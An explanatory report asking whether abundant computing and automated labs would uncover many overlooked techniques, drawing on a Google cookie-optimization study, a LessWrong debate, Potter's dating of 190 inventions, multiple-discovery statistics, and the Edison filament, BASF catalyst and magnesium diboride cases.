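# Would abundant computing and automated manufacturing reveal many techniques that researchers have overlooked?

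## What the question asks and what each side claims

An innovation overhang is a stock of workable techniques that existing knowledge and tools allow but nobody has tried or noticed, and that researchers could find quickly if trials became cheap. Whether such a stock exists, and how big it is, matters more as computing gets cheaper and machines do more of the building and testing. Some forecasters expect many discoveries in a short time, while others expect few because they think discovery mostly depends on something that extra trials cannot supply.

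In this report, a technique is any repeatable way of getting a result, such as a chemical reaction, a device design, an algorithm, or a method of proof. An overlooked technique is one that nobody has tried, although people could make it work with what they already know and own. Whether a technique counts as overlooked depends on the date. The transistor was not overlooked in 1500, because nobody then could have purified the materials for one.

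### Why a technique goes untried

A technique can go untried because a necessary tool, material or piece of knowledge is missing, because nobody has thought of it, because testing it costs too much, or because nobody has a motive to test it. These reasons often occur together, and it can be hard to tell which of them delayed an invention that arrived decades late.

Computing and automated manufacturing can be considered separately, because a computer can choose which experiments to run while people do the physical work. *Bayesian Optimization for a Better Dessert* (Kochanski, Golovin and colleagues, 2017) describes 144 experiments at Google in which a computer program suggested chocolate chip cookie recipes and people mixed the dough, baked it, and tasted and scored the cookies. The program used Bayesian optimization. It fitted a statistical model to the scores so far, used the model to predict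 how untried recipes would score and how uncertain each prediction was, and suggested the recipe with the largest expected improvement.

Each pass through that loop is a trial, meaning one test of one candidate, in a computer or in the physical world. The set of all candidates is the search space, and its size is easy to underestimate. On the first day, the recipes varied in six ways: the salt, the total sugar, the share of brown sugar, the vanilla, the quantity of chips and the type of chip (dark, milk or white). With six levels for each of the five quantities, there are 6⁵ × 3 = 23,328 possible recipes. Later recipes also included cayenne pepper and orange extract. At six levels each, those two multiply the total by 36, to 839,808, compared with the 144 recipes the Google group baked.

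Most of the other recipes were never baked because each trial took too much effort. A trial in Pittsburgh took about twenty cookies, and roughly thirty people returned forms at each tasting. A trial at the headquarters in Mountain View, California, took about a thousand cookies. Abundant computing would barely reduce this effort, because no program could taste a cookie. An automated bakery would do the mixing and baking, but people would still have to do the tasting. For a technique that can be tested entirely inside a computer, such as a new way of sorting a list, abundant computing would remove nearly all the effort of running trials, and a robot would not help.

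Abundant computing also helps, up to a point, when nobody has thought of the technique. The program produced mixtures that a cook would not have written down. The kitchen staff in Mountain View insisted on the right to veto or edit its recipes, used it mostly in the early rounds, and later let even odd ones through. However, people had drawn up the list of ingredients. The program could work out how much cayenne to add but could not have come up with cayenne itself, and automated manufacturing does not change that.

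Neither abundant computing nor automated manufacturing helps with a recipe that calls for a sweetener no chemist can yet make. Much of the argument depends on one exception, when the missing prerequisite is computing power itself. An algorithm from 1990 that needed a thousand times the computing power then available became overlooked only when hardware could run it and nobody went back to it.

Researchers also need a reason to try a technique, and neither kind of machine provides one. Bakeries already sold cookies that people liked. The Google group baked theirs because they wanted an example that would show people outside machine learning what this sort of optimization could do. A test that takes an afternoon needs a weaker reason than one that takes a year, but somebody must still decide to use the machine's time on cookies.

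The debate also uses the terms hit rate and test validity. The hit rate is the share of trials that yield something useful. Test validity is how well success in a cheap test predicts success in the use that matters, and it was a problem in the cookie experiments. Kochanski and colleagues fed the Pittsburgh scores into the Californian experiments to give the program a head start, but concluded that this may have helped less than they had hoped. The best Californian recipe had far less sugar than one of the two best Pittsburgh recipes, and little or no cayenne. They could not explain the difference. Tastes might differ between the two places, but the Californian dough had also been refrigerated overnight, and the Californian tasters were having lunch, whereas the Pittsburgh tasters had come for an experiment among colleagues.

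A bottleneck is the input whose scarcity limits progress even when the other inputs are plentiful. Suppose a trial takes eight days of work and two days of waiting for tasters. Machines that did all the work instantly would make the trial five times faster, but no improvement in the machines could cut it below two days.

### The claim that research is full of loose threads

In December 2024, people on the forum LessWrong were arguing about how soon AI would match human abilities in general. Some expected AI systems to take over the engineering side of AI research, meaning coding and running experiments, and so make research several times faster. An objector replied that engineering is the less important part, and that if the field still needs new concepts and AI cannot produce them, faster engineering leaves the more important part undone.

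Nathan Helm-Burger disagreed and gave the plainest statement of the optimistic claim. Helm-Burger wrote that published work in computer science and neuroscience is full of leads that researchers have not fully pursued, which amount to an innovation overhang. Automated researchers could combine ideas from different papers, extend known ideas slightly, or try forgotten ones at large scale on modern hardware. Helm-Burger argued that many of these attempts would succeed even if the success rate was low. To test whether AI was ready for this work, Helm-Burger proposed giving it two existing papers and having it find a plausible hypothesis that joins their assumptions, design, code and run the experiment, and report the result.

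The optimist's case depends mostly on a search being worthwhile even at a low hit rate. A search pays for itself when h × V > c, where h is the hit rate, V is the value of a hit, and c is the cost of a trial, including the cost of checking the result. If a hit is worth $100,000 and a trial costs $1,000, more than one trial in a hundred has to succeed. If a trial costs $10, the threshold falls to one in ten thousand. At that cost, an optimist need not believe that even one in a thousand neglected ideas is good.

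The idea that published papers contain unnoticed discoveries is much older than AI agents. In *Two medical literatures that are logically but not bibliographically connected*, Swanson (1987) compared 25 articles on how dietary fish oil changes the blood with 34 articles on how similar changes might relieve Raynaud's disease, a condition in which cold makes small blood vessels in the fingers and toes constrict sharply. No citations connected the two groups. Together, they implied that fish oil might help Raynaud's patients, which nobody had proposed. Swanson later reported that doctors at Albany Medical College had run a controlled trial with 32 patients and concluded that the supplements may improve tolerance to cold.

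The link between fish oil and Raynaud's really had been overlooked, and somebody found it by reading. But one success isn't enough to estimate how often such searches would succeed. A thousand topics make 499,500 pairs, and nobody knows how many a machine would have to check for each link like this one. The reading also produced only a hypothesis, which doctors had to test by giving fish oil to patients.

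The first question to Helm-Burger was whether programmers' time or the cost of computing was the bottleneck. One answer was that both might be, because increasing the supply of either alone would make the other the limit. A participant who had talked to people at the large AI companies thought computing was a much tighter constraint. According to this participant, researchers there easily found useful ways to use all the computing they could get, and a new recruit's experiments cost the company more than the recruit's salary. If that is right, software that writes experiments faster will mainly lengthen the wait for computing.

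Helm-Burger accepted most of this and replied on two points. First, what is scarce depends on the kind of experiment. Checking how a small change affects a very large model takes a lot of computing but little of people's time, while trying many unfamiliar ideas on small models takes modest computing and a lot of time. Searching for overlooked techniques looks more like the small-model work. Second, companies can reallocate their computing. Helm-Burger guessed that they use 63% of it to train new models, 33% to run finished ones and 4% for experiments. A company that stopped training could raise the share for experiments from 4% to 67%.

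The split was only a guess, and no company could keep up such a switch for long without falling behind on products. Helm-Burger acknowledged that the surge would come only if the people at the top made it a priority, and said they were then busy scaling up existing methods. The disagreement about computing is therefore partly about those leaders' motives.

### Three grounds for doubt

The optimistic claim holds only if useful techniques lie within the space that machines would search, a test that needs few resources can identify them, and the tests run quickly. Critics have challenged each of these conditions.

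One group holds that good ideas are scarce. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that in AI there are "more companies than ideas by quite a bit". Sutskever described two bottlenecks, ideas and the computing and engineering needed to carry them out. In the 1990s computing was scarce, and people with good ideas could build only small demonstrations that convinced nobody. Sutskever thinks this has changed. AlexNet, the image-recognition network of 2012, took two graphics processors to build. No experiment in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used more than 64. If ideas that important took so little computing to test, it is hard to blame a lack of computing for the absence of the next one. But the remark about the 1990s also supports the other side, because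 Helm-Burger proposed searching for ideas that failed for lack of a bigger computer.

One participant in the LessWrong discussion offered belief propagation as the kind of insight that more machines would not have produced sooner. This algorithm works out probabilities in a network of related facts by passing messages between neighbours. Judea Pearl presented it in 1982, though a 1960s mainframe could have run it. Others pointed out that Robert Gallager had published essentially the same method in 1962 for decoding error-correcting codes, and that the match came to light only in the 1990s. The example is therefore both an insight that took decades and an unexplored lead in a published paper. Which description matters more depends on whether a machine analysing Gallager's paper in 1965 would have found the method's other uses.

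Good hypotheses can also be scarce simply because there are so many possible ones. Ten possible causes, ten effects and ten mechanisms make a thousand hypotheses, and every further detail with ten options multiplies the number by ten. An excellent judge of poetry would not find a good poem among a million random strings of words, because there would be none to find. Optimists correctly answer that a model trained on the scientific literature does not propose hypotheses at random, but the question is then how much better than random its proposals are.

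Another objection is that small-scale tests mislead. AI researchers usually run such tests on small models, and critics say that tricks that work in small models often fail in large ones, and vice versa. Tricks can also conflict. One may need the model's internal data in a certain form, while another gains speed by always keeping that data in a different form, so an engineer has to drop one or find a clever way to reconcile them. On this view, ten times as many small experiments would bring far less than ten times the progress, and the scarce resource is research taste, the skill of choosing problems and experiments worth the effort. Patel put a version of this objection to Sutskever, asking how a company with fifty ideas could tell the next transformer from a brittle idea without testing at large scale. Sutskever replied that proving an idea does not take the largest scale.

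When few candidates work, a poor test can produce mostly false successes. In a hypothetical search of 100,000 candidates, one in a thousand works, and the test passes 90% of the good ones and 5% of the bad. It passes 90 good candidates and 4,995 bad ones, so fewer than 2% of the apparent successes are real. Testing ten times as many candidates would produce ten times as many of both and leave that share unchanged. Cutting the rate of false passes from 5% to 0.5% would raise the share to about 15% with the same number of trials.

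The last objection is that physical processes are slow. If dough needs a night in the refrigerator, automating the bakery does not shorten that time. More refrigerators let the bakery test more recipes at once, which helps a lot when the recipes are independent. But if each recipe builds on the scores of the one before, fifty recipes take at least fifty days, however many machines the bakery has. Other trials are far slower. One participant in the LessWrong discussion imagined training an AI to run a start-up. The trial would last several years and cost as much as a start-up, and it would still be uncertain how much of the result was luck.

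## Inventions that could have been made earlier, 1800 to 1970

The history of invention should show whether researchers routinely leave workable techniques untried. For any past invention, we can count the years between the arrival of its last prerequisite (the last missing tool, material or piece of knowledge) and the first time someone built it. Long gaps would mean that earlier generations overlooked many techniques. If the gaps were short, that would mean inventors usually build things soon after they become possible, so a faster search would have found little.

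In *Ideas Behind Their Time* (Marginal Revolution, 2010), the economist Alex Tabarrok used the title phrase for ideas that could have come much earlier than they did. He contrasted them with ideas ahead of their time, such as Leonardo da Vinci's helicopter, and ideas that occurred to several people at once, such as calculus. Adam Smith could have run economic experiments, but experimental economics took off only in the 1960s. Aristotle or one of his students could have recommended randomised trials. The film effect "bullet time" needs only several cameras that fire from different angles, yet film-makers rarely used it before *The Matrix* in 1999.

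Tabarrok also suggested that such ideas might be unusually hard to find because anyone who proposes one has to explain why, if it is so good, nobody has done it already. A proposal that depends on a brand-new component doesn't face that question. A program that tests candidates without first requiring an explanation might have an advantage, although the people funding the trials could still ask for one.

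### Potter's study of 190 inventions

A few examples cannot show how common late inventions are. Brian Potter, who writes the newsletter Construction Physics, tried to count them there in 2026, using the list from his *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025). The list contains about 190 inventions from 1800 to 1970, drawn from a Wikipedia timeline that includes only those with a profound, global and lasting effect.

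Potter asked Claude Opus 4.7, an AI model from Anthropic, whether people could have made each invention earlier. The test was whether a skilled workshop team could have done it within five years. For each invention, Claude gave the earliest plausible date and a later date by which the work would have been straightforward.

The earliest plausible date fell within 50 years of the actual one for 107 of the 166 inventions with dates (64%), and the earliest straightforward date did so for 150 (90%). Tabarrok discussed the results in May 2026, in the second part of Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time*, and found them reassuring because most useful technologies seem to arrive quite soon after they become possible. The aeroplane is typical. It needed an engine with a high ratio of power to weight, which existed by about 1880, so powered flight became feasible in the late 1880s, and the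 Wright brothers flew in 1903.

But thirty inventions had gaps of more than a century, and people made 29 of them before 1900. (These gaps must run from the plausible date, since only sixteen inventions came more than 50 years after their straightforward date.) An invention made before 1900 and more than a century late was already possible before 1800, and the list includes only inventions made from 1800 on. If Claude's dates are right, a good workshop in 1800 could have made at least 29 inventions of great historical importance that nobody had yet made, which is a sizeable innovation overhang.

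Less expensive trials might not have produced some of these inventions any sooner. Tabarrok suggests that the stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete could have been invented much earlier, and canning and the Jacquard loom (which weaves patterns from punched cards) somewhat earlier. He asks whether there is a pattern, but there may not be one. René Laennec's first stethoscope, in 1816, was a rolled-up sheaf of paper. Anyone could have tried that centuries earlier for almost no money, but nobody had thought of it. Chemists had known ether since the sixteenth century, but testing it as an anaesthetic meant risking a patient's life. Testing canning meant waiting weeks or months to learn whether the food had kept, and automation would not have shortened that wait.

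Reinforced concrete is probably the best of these cases for the optimists. Finding a good design means casting beams with iron in different positions and loading them until they break, and machines could do a lot of that.

Only one invention from the twentieth century came more than a century late. Inventors may have become quicker, but inventions also came to depend more on recent components. ENIAC, the first fully electronic computer, dates from 1945 and needed vacuum tubes that could amplify a signal, which date from 1907, so it came at most 38 years late. Inventions that depend on recent components can only have short delays, and those delays are little evidence of whether people are overlooking uses for older components.

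### Missing technology and missing science

Potter's study also covered what had prevented each invention until it became possible. The obstacle was missing technology more often than missing science. Usually the scientific knowledge already existed, and the last thing to arrive was a material, a component or a way of making parts accurately.

This supports the optimists' case. A missing scientific principle can hold up a field until someone has an insight, and it is unclear how machinery would speed that up. Engineers more often get a lighter engine or a purer metal by building many versions and keeping the ones that work, as Edison's laboratory did with lamp filaments. If automated workshops can do this faster, prerequisites and the inventions that depend on them will arrive sooner.

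The short delays, however, support the sceptics' view. If inventors usually make a thing within a few decades of its becoming possible, fewer opportunities lie unused at any moment. The two findings are compatible, and together they suggest that cheap building and testing would speed up invention for as long as they stayed cheap, but that the initial burst, which is what an overhang would produce, would be modest.

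### How far to trust the dates

Potter's rule dates an invention to when a team could have produced a working example, which may be long before anyone could have produced a useful one. Jason Crawford, who writes The Roots of Progress, argues in *Epistemic standards for “Why did it take so long to invent X?”* that this difference is crucial. Hero of Alexandria described a small steam turbine in the first century. It worked but could not have driven anything, so it does not show that Rome could have had steam power, as people sometimes conclude. By one analysis that Crawford cites, James Watt's engine produced a quarter of a million times more torque.

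The choice of date matters in modern cases too. The creator of a project to chart more than 1,550 technologies and the links between them had to decide which date to give the light-emitting diode, according to an account in the magazine Asterisk. Oleg Losev had a working one in 1927, two American companies reinvented it in 1962, and Hewlett-Packard produced the first practical displays in 1968, so the date can vary by 41 years depending on the definition. A rule that accepts any working example will tend to put the earliest possible date too early and make the delay look too long, which favours the optimistic view that researchers have overlooked many techniques.

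Hindsight adds a bias in the same direction. The question to Claude names the invention, so the imaginary workshop team already knows what to build, which is nearly all there was to inventing the stethoscope.

The dates also rest on the judgement of an AI, Claude, which can be wrong about history and can overlook a necessary part that historians have also overlooked. Crawford once described the earliest forerunner of the bicycle, from the early nineteenth century, as wood with iron tyres, both ancient technologies. The writer Nick Szabo pointed out that it reportedly had brass bearings, which were much newer and perhaps essential. Crawford's standard for saying that an invention could have come earlier is therefore that one has to examine every part, material and manufacturing process and rule each out as the obstacle.

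Potter published the prompt and the full answer for every invention, so a historian can check the parts and dates on which a verdict depends. Such checks catch plain mistakes, but they cannot show whether a workshop in 1790 would have succeeded within five years, because nobody ran that experiment. The gap between Claude's two dates gives some idea of the uncertainty. By the plausible date, 59 inventions were more than 50 years late, and by the straightforward date, 16 were.

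The list's most serious weakness for this report is that it includes only inventions that somebody eventually made. An invention that became possible in 1850 and that nobody has thought of since has the longest delay, but it cannot appear. When new possibilities are multiplying, as they were after the arrival of electricity, the list also overrepresents inventions made soon after they became possible, because many of the slower ones have yet to be made. So the study may overstate the delays of the inventions it includes and still understate how much people were missing.

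### When a delay is surprising

*When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?* (Crawford, The Roots of Progress) measures the delay from when an invention meets two conditions. It must be technically possible, in a version powerful and reliable enough for practical use, and there must be a market for it at a price people will pay. Someone then has to get the idea, find the time and money, and work through the failures. Crawford expects that to take years for a recent invention, decades for one in the eighteenth or nineteenth century, and centuries for an earlier one. Crawford is therefore not surprised that more than fifty years passed between Thomas Newcomen's steam engine and Watt's, or that more than ten passed between Alexander Fleming's discovery of penicillin and its development into a drug.

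The test does explain some apparent delays. Ships did not use flags to send messages until the late 1700s. The flags were only coloured cloth, but sailors needed a telescope to make out their details at a distance, so the delay should be measured from when ships began to carry telescopes. Other delays are harder to explain. According to a collection of late inventions on The Roots of Progress, the historian Anton Howes found no technological, economic, legal or social barrier to the flying shuttle, a device that speeds up weaving, before its invention in 1733. Cloth was a huge industry, so there was a strong incentive to invent it.

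Crawford writes that he cannot think of a delay the model fails to explain. One reader objected that a model which can always appeal to social conditions is hard to prove wrong. The objection seems fair, because a forty-year delay in 1850 counts as normal under the model, and a delay of twenty or sixty years would too.

Crawford gives ordinary reasons why inventions took so long, but these explain the delays without showing that overlooked techniques are mostly an illusion. The reasons include the small number of inventors, the slow spread of news between them and the shortage of money for experiments, all of which cheap automated research would change. More experiments would not remove other causes, such as a lack of buyers or a social taboo.

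### What simultaneous invention shows

The oldest argument that researchers overlook little comes from inventions that two or more people made independently. Alexander Graham Bell, for example, filed for a patent on the telephone a few hours before Elisha Gray did. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of about 150 such discoveries and inventions. *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (Merton, 1963) argued that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are working on the problem. According to *Classics in Historiography of Science*, Merton had gone further in 1961 and proposed that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiple. For instance, many of Henry Cavendish's findings stayed unknown after his death, and other people made them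 again.

In 2025, Potter estimated how often more than one person independently pursued the same invention by checking every invention on the list of 190. Examples alone can't establish this rate, because nobody knows how many inventions had only one inventor. For 105 of the 190, at least two people had described a plausible mechanism, made a serious attempt or succeeded. For 72, or 38%, there were at least two successes or near-successes. Inventors in England and Scotland made more than thirty attempts at a mechanical reaper between 1786 and 1831, and seven men in four countries discovered stainless steel without knowing of one another. Potter had to judge which efforts were independent, but concluded that the ideas behind important inventions are often in some sense obvious.

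Independent discovery is much less common in ordinary research. *How common is independent discovery?*, Matt Clancy's review of the measured rates, gives a rate of only about 2 to 3% for academic papers. When the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academics in 1966, 1.2% said that someone had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were on average halfway through their projects, someone else would get the result first in about 2.5% of projects. In structural biology, where researchers deposit protein structures in a shared database before publication, two teams had independently worked on 2.9% of proteins. For American patents the rate was about 0.02%.

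The difference probably comes from importance. Obviously important problems attract many people, and Potter's list contains only inventions that changed history. Clancy shows how much this matters over time. An idea with a 3% chance of discovery each year has a 54% chance of remaining undiscovered after twenty years (0.97²⁰). At 10% a year, that chance falls to 12% (0.9²⁰). Ideas whose importance becomes clear only after their discovery are the most likely to be overlooked, because few people are looking for them.

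Even a high rate of simultaneous invention is compatible with many misses. Simonton, in *Select Publication Abstracts*, describes a 1978 analysis of the lists by Merton and by Ogburn and Thomas. A model of pure chance, the Poisson distribution, accounted for almost all the variation in how many people had made each discovery. In that model every possible discovery has the same average number of independent discoverers, λ, and the chance that it has none is e^(−λ). Among the discoveries that somebody does make, the share with two or more discoverers is

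(1 − e^(−λ) − λe^(−λ)) / (1 − e^(−λ)).

Potter's 38% corresponds to a λ of about 0.9, and e^(−0.9) is 0.41. On these assumptions, people would have missed about 41% of the possible inventions, or roughly 130 in addition to the 190 they made. This estimate is shaky. Once an invention is published, other people stop working on it, so would-be second discoverers go uncounted and the estimate comes out too high. On the other hand, some possible inventions are harder to find than others, and the hard ones would raise the number missed. Still, Simonton drew the same general conclusion, that chance leaves a large proportion of possible discoveries unmade.

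Discoveries that several people make at about the same time can still be late. Ogburn and Thomas listed five people for the use of ether as an anaesthetic, one in 1842 and four in 1846, and anaesthesia is one of the most delayed inventions in Potter's study. Three botanists arrived at Gregor Mendel's laws of heredity in 1900, 35 years after Mendel had presented them. In both cases the technique or result had long been available, but Merton's second condition, attention, was missing until several people turned to the problem at about the same time.

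The Cold War was close to an experiment on whether able researchers can go decades without finding what others know, because it kept Soviet and American mathematicians partly apart. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had spent twenty years asking around in America about one problem without success. After the Cold War ended, he took it to a Soviet colleague and learned that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems.

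### How many inventions were waiting

The delays can be turned into a rough estimate of the stock. If six people an hour join a queue and each waits ten minutes, the queue contains one person on average. The general rule is

waiting stock = arrival rate × average wait.

Suppose that sixty major inventions become possible over seventy years, and that each waits ten years before someone makes it. Then 60/70, or about 0.86, become possible each year, and at any time about nine (0.86 × 10) are possible but not yet made. This is an illustration, and the ten-year wait is an assumption. The result is proportional to the wait, so a wait of fifty years would give about 43.

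Whatever the arrival rate, the stock of inventions that are possible but not yet made equals the number that would normally appear during one average wait. A perfect search that began tomorrow would therefore deliver ten years' worth of major inventions at once. After that, it could find new ones only as they became possible, at 0.86 a year, unless these inventions supplied prerequisites for more. They might well do so, just as the punched cards of the Jacquard loom led, through Babbage's designs and the tabulating machines of the 1890 American census, towards the computer.

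The figure of nine also covers only inventions on the scale of the telephone. Helm-Burger's loose threads are much smaller, and small findings may take longer to be discovered after they become possible. If the chance of discovery is the same every year, the average delay is one divided by that chance, which is ten years at 10% and forty years at 2.5%. At 2.5%, a field in which 1,000 modest findings became possible each year would have 40,000 still undiscovered. Most would be worth little, and some would not be worth the effort of checking. The estimate also leaves out everything that nobody would ever have found without the machines, because there is no historical delay to measure.

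## Searching by hand and what it missed, 1879 to 2001

Two industrial laboratories ran very large searches long before computers could help. Thomas Edison's staff at Menlo Park, New Jersey, wanted a filament, the thin strip that glows in a lamp when current passes through it. At the German chemical firm BASF, Alwin Mittasch's group wanted a catalyst for making ammonia, a substance that speeds up the reaction without being used up. Both groups succeeded, but over the following century researchers left some easy tests undone for decades.

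### Edison's filament

By 1878 inventors had spent decades trying to make a lamp from a glowing strip. Carbon could stand heat that melted platinum, but unlike platinum it burned in whatever air remained in the bulb. Tungsten also has a higher melting point than platinum, but nobody could yet draw it into a thin filament, according to *the platinum filament lamp*, an account from the Edison Papers project at Rutgers University.

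Edison narrowed the choice by working out how much copper a lighting system would need. He wanted customers to switch each lamp on and off separately, as they did with gas, so each lamp needed its own connection to the mains. As the Edison Papers' *conceiving the system* explains, he knew from basic electrical laws that such a system would be affordable only if the lamps had a high resistance. If a lamp of resistance R uses power P, the square of its current is P/R, and a supply wire of resistance r loses

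I²r = Pr/R

as heat. For the same light and the same loss, a 100-ohm lamp therefore needs a hundredth of the copper that a 1-ohm lamp needs. This ruled out the thick, low-resistance burners that rivals were using, however well they glowed.

Edison began with platinum. Because it has a low resistance, his staff had to wind long spirals of thin wire, and the spirals broke. In January 1879 he found that platinum absorbed air as it heated, which weakened it, so he decided to put the wire in a vacuum. His staff searched technical journals for the best pumps. They combined two mercury pumps, one fast and one that removed more of the air, and hired a glassblower. The platinum lamps improved but still failed within hours.

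Platinum was also too expensive. Edison sent a circular to American mining districts, wrote to ambassadors in countries with platinum mines, and had ores tested in the laboratory. This search was about as thorough as the later one for filaments, but it produced no cheap supply.

The new pumps made carbon usable by producing a better vacuum. Charred paper had burned up in some of Edison's earliest lamps because a hand pump left too much air in the bulb. On 22 October 1879 his assistant Charles Batchelor tried carbonized cotton thread. The Edison Papers give its starting resistance as 113 ohms. The thread burned for 13½ hours, and then the staff added battery cells, which made the bulb overheat and crack an hour later. In a popular story, a lamp burned for forty hours from 21 October, but the laboratory's records contain no evidence of this, according to Invention & Technology's *New Light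 on Edison's Light*.

The staff then carbonized many of the materials they had at hand. Batchelor's list for 27 October has twenty items, including woods, papers, cork, coconut shell and fishing line. By mid-November the best filament was charred cardboard, which was similar to what Edison had abandoned a year earlier.

Cardboard was good enough for a demonstration but not for a lamp that had to last hundreds of hours. Under a microscope, its fibres lay in dense clumps with holes between them. Edison concluded that he needed a plant with parallel fibres, and a chemist, Otto Moses, surveyed the scientific literature on carbon materials to guide the search. The experiments then concentrated on grasses and canes, according to the Edison Papers. On 1 December 1880, Batchelor ordered that all laboratory lamps from that date use bamboo filaments.

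Nobody knows how many materials they tried. The Franklin Institute's *Edison's Lightbulb* quotes Edison's recollection of "no fewer than 6,000 vegetable growths". But the blog Brandywine Books reports the Edison Papers' finding that nobody kept count, and that in 1890 Edison spoke of 3,000 theories. The lamp numbers are firmer evidence. In Charles Flammer's *Notebook Entry* of July 1880, lamp 1260 has a filament of bamboo from the top of a fan, and lamp 1248 dates from the day before, so the laboratory was making about a dozen lamps a day. If the numbering had no gaps, the laboratory made roughly 1,250 lamps before it tried bamboo, some of which must have been tests of other parts.

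Trials became much more expensive once the staff had tested the nearby materials. Edison spent about $100,000 on sending collectors to Asia, South America and the Caribbean. His lamps used a Japanese bamboo filament for nearly nine years. James Ricalton, a schoolteacher, spent a year in Asia and found fibres that performed far better in tests than the factory's, but when he returned, Edison told him that they already had a satisfactory artificial filament.

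### Mittasch's catalyst

In 1908 the chemist Fritz Haber proposed that BASF make ammonia by combining hydrogen and nitrogen at high pressure. The reaction needed a catalyst, and the best ones Haber had found were osmium and uranium. Neither was practical, as Carl Bosch, who led the project, explained in his Nobel lecture (Bosch (1932), *The development of the chemical high pressure method*). The world's supply of osmium was a few kilograms, and in its active form it turned to vapour on contact with air. Uranium was expensive, and small amounts of oxygen or water spoiled it.

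BASF set up a workshop to build small test reactors. Haber's design had drawbacks for long experiments, so Bosch's staff redesigned it, and 24 of the new reactors ran day and night for years. BASF eventually ran about 20,000 tests. Each test took a long time because a catalyst had to keep working as well as start well. If the average was two days, which is only an assumption, 20,000 tests would have taken one reactor about 110 years and 24 reactors less than five.

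Mittasch used his earlier work to choose candidates. He had spent the previous five years on another way of capturing nitrogen, through compounds that included nitrides (compounds of nitrogen with a metal). According to Beer, in *Mittasch, Alwin*, he assumed that the catalyst briefly formed a nitride during the ammonia reaction, and he remembered that nitrides form best in the presence of certain stable oxides. So he looked for metals mixed with such oxides. Without a guide like this, 20,000 tests would have covered only a small share of the possible mixtures. Fifty substances taken three at a time make 19,600 mixtures, even before varying the proportions.

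The winning mixture was iron with oxides of aluminium and potassium. Iron had been one of the standard catalysts before Haber's work, but it was slower and needed more heat. BASF's patent on the role of the additives dates from April 1910, so the main idea came early, and many of the 20,000 tests must have gone into refining it. Manufacturers still use essentially the same catalyst. Bosch said that his group had a roughly correct idea from the start of how the mixtures worked, but that a proper explanation took many years.

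The catalyst was useless without a reactor that could hold the gases. The first two production tubes burst after 80 hours because hot, compressed hydrogen had entered the steel and removed its carbon. Bosch's staff searched systematically for another metal to line and protect the steel, but hydrogen either destroyed or passed through every one they tested.

Bosch then noticed that the reactor wall both held the pressure and kept the gas in, and that separate parts could do this. A thin lining of soft steel kept the gas in, and a thick steel jacket held the pressure, with small holes to let out any hydrogen that seeped through the lining. The first test reactor of this kind worked. BASF's *1913 / First Ammonia Synthesis Plant* dates the start of production at Oppau to 1913. This project supports both sides of the debate, because thousands of trials produced the catalyst, while the wall design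 came from an idea that one trial was enough to confirm. Later studies did, however, find alloy steels that resist hydrogen.

### Why these searches worked

Both laboratories had a clear target, so the staff could easily tell whether a trial had succeeded. Their tests also closely resembled the final use. A test lamp was a real lamp, and a test reactor held the same high-pressure gases as the factory's reactors. Trials were either quick, as with most filaments, or slow but easy to run in parallel.

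Even so, the initial goal was incomplete in both cases. Osmium was a very good catalyst for making ammonia, and a machine told only to maximise the yield might have stopped there. Cardboard filaments also gave a good light. People had to notice that osmium was too scarce and that cardboard would not last, and then change what they were looking for.

These two searches are famous because they succeeded, so their hit rates are weak evidence about searches in general. Few people have heard of Edison's search for platinum, which took place in the same laboratory in the same year.

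### Graphene and magnesium diboride

People with a clear target measure only what they are looking for, so they can miss other discoveries. Edison's staff recorded resistance, brightness and how many hours a bulb lasted. They may also have made graphene, a form of carbon in sheets one atom thick, without knowing it.

Eddy, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for Graphene Formation in Thomas Edison's 1879 Carbon Filament Experiments*, put 110 volts across a carbonized bamboo filament for 20 seconds. The filament reached about 2,170 °C, and its resistance when cool fell from 353 to 234 ohms. When they shone a laser on it, the ratio of two peaks in the scattered light had risen from 0.21 to 0.70. Researchers usually take a ratio of at least 0.3 as a sign of graphene. An electron microscope showed stacked sheets among some unchanged carbon.

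This doesn't prove that Edison made graphene. His staff didn't turn to bamboo until 1880, and Rice University's *Rice researchers replicating Edison's 1879 light bulb experiments* says that any graphene in the original lamp would probably have become graphite during its 13-hour test. An earlier study of a heated lamp filament identified the material as a kind of graphite. One of the Rice researchers owns shares in a company that makes graphene by rapid electrical heating.

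Even if Edison did make graphene in 1879, making it was not a technique that researchers overlooked, because nobody then had an instrument that could identify graphene. More trials would have produced more of it, but nobody would have recognised it.

Magnesium diboride is a much better example of an overlooked discovery. Chemists knew the structure of this simple compound of magnesium and boron by the mid-1950s, and suppliers sold it as a powder. In January 2001, Jun Akimitsu's group at Aoyama Gakuin University in Tokyo announced that the compound superconducts, or carries current without resistance, below 39 kelvin (−234 °C). The previous record for ordinary metallic compounds, set in 1973, was about 23 kelvin.

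Nobody had tested magnesium diboride, probably mainly because it looked unpromising. Bernd Matthias, who discovered hundreds of superconductors, had advised looking among compounds of transition metals, such as niobium, preferably those with a cubic crystal structure. Magnesium is not a transition metal, and the compound's crystals are hexagonal. Researchers who did test diborides mostly chose those of transition metals, with poor results. After 1986 much of the field moved to copper oxides, which superconduct at far higher temperatures.

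Two chemists came close to discovering the compound's superconductivity in 1957, when they measured its heat capacity from about 18 kelvin to room temperature. That range includes the superconducting transition, but they did not report it. The transition changes the heat capacity only slightly, so it is easy to miss in an experiment with another purpose. Measuring the electrical resistance would have made it obvious.

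The discovery required no new instrument, material or theory. Laboratories had been cooling samples with liquid helium for decades, and the standard theory of superconductivity, from 1957, explains the essentials of the compound's behavior, although nobody had used it to predict that the compound would superconduct. Researchers only lacked a reason to cool this particular powder. Akimitsu's group came across it while working on other boron compounds.

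A machine that cooled each compound in a chemical supplier's catalogue and measured its resistance would have found magnesium diboride without needing a reason to test it. The test is quick and directly measures the property that matters, zero resistance, although a useful wire must also carry large currents and be practical to manufacture. This is probably the strongest historical case for the optimists. It also shows a limit, since physicists quickly searched for related compounds and found no other diboride that superconducts at close to the same temperature at ordinary pressure.

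### Undiscovered public knowledge

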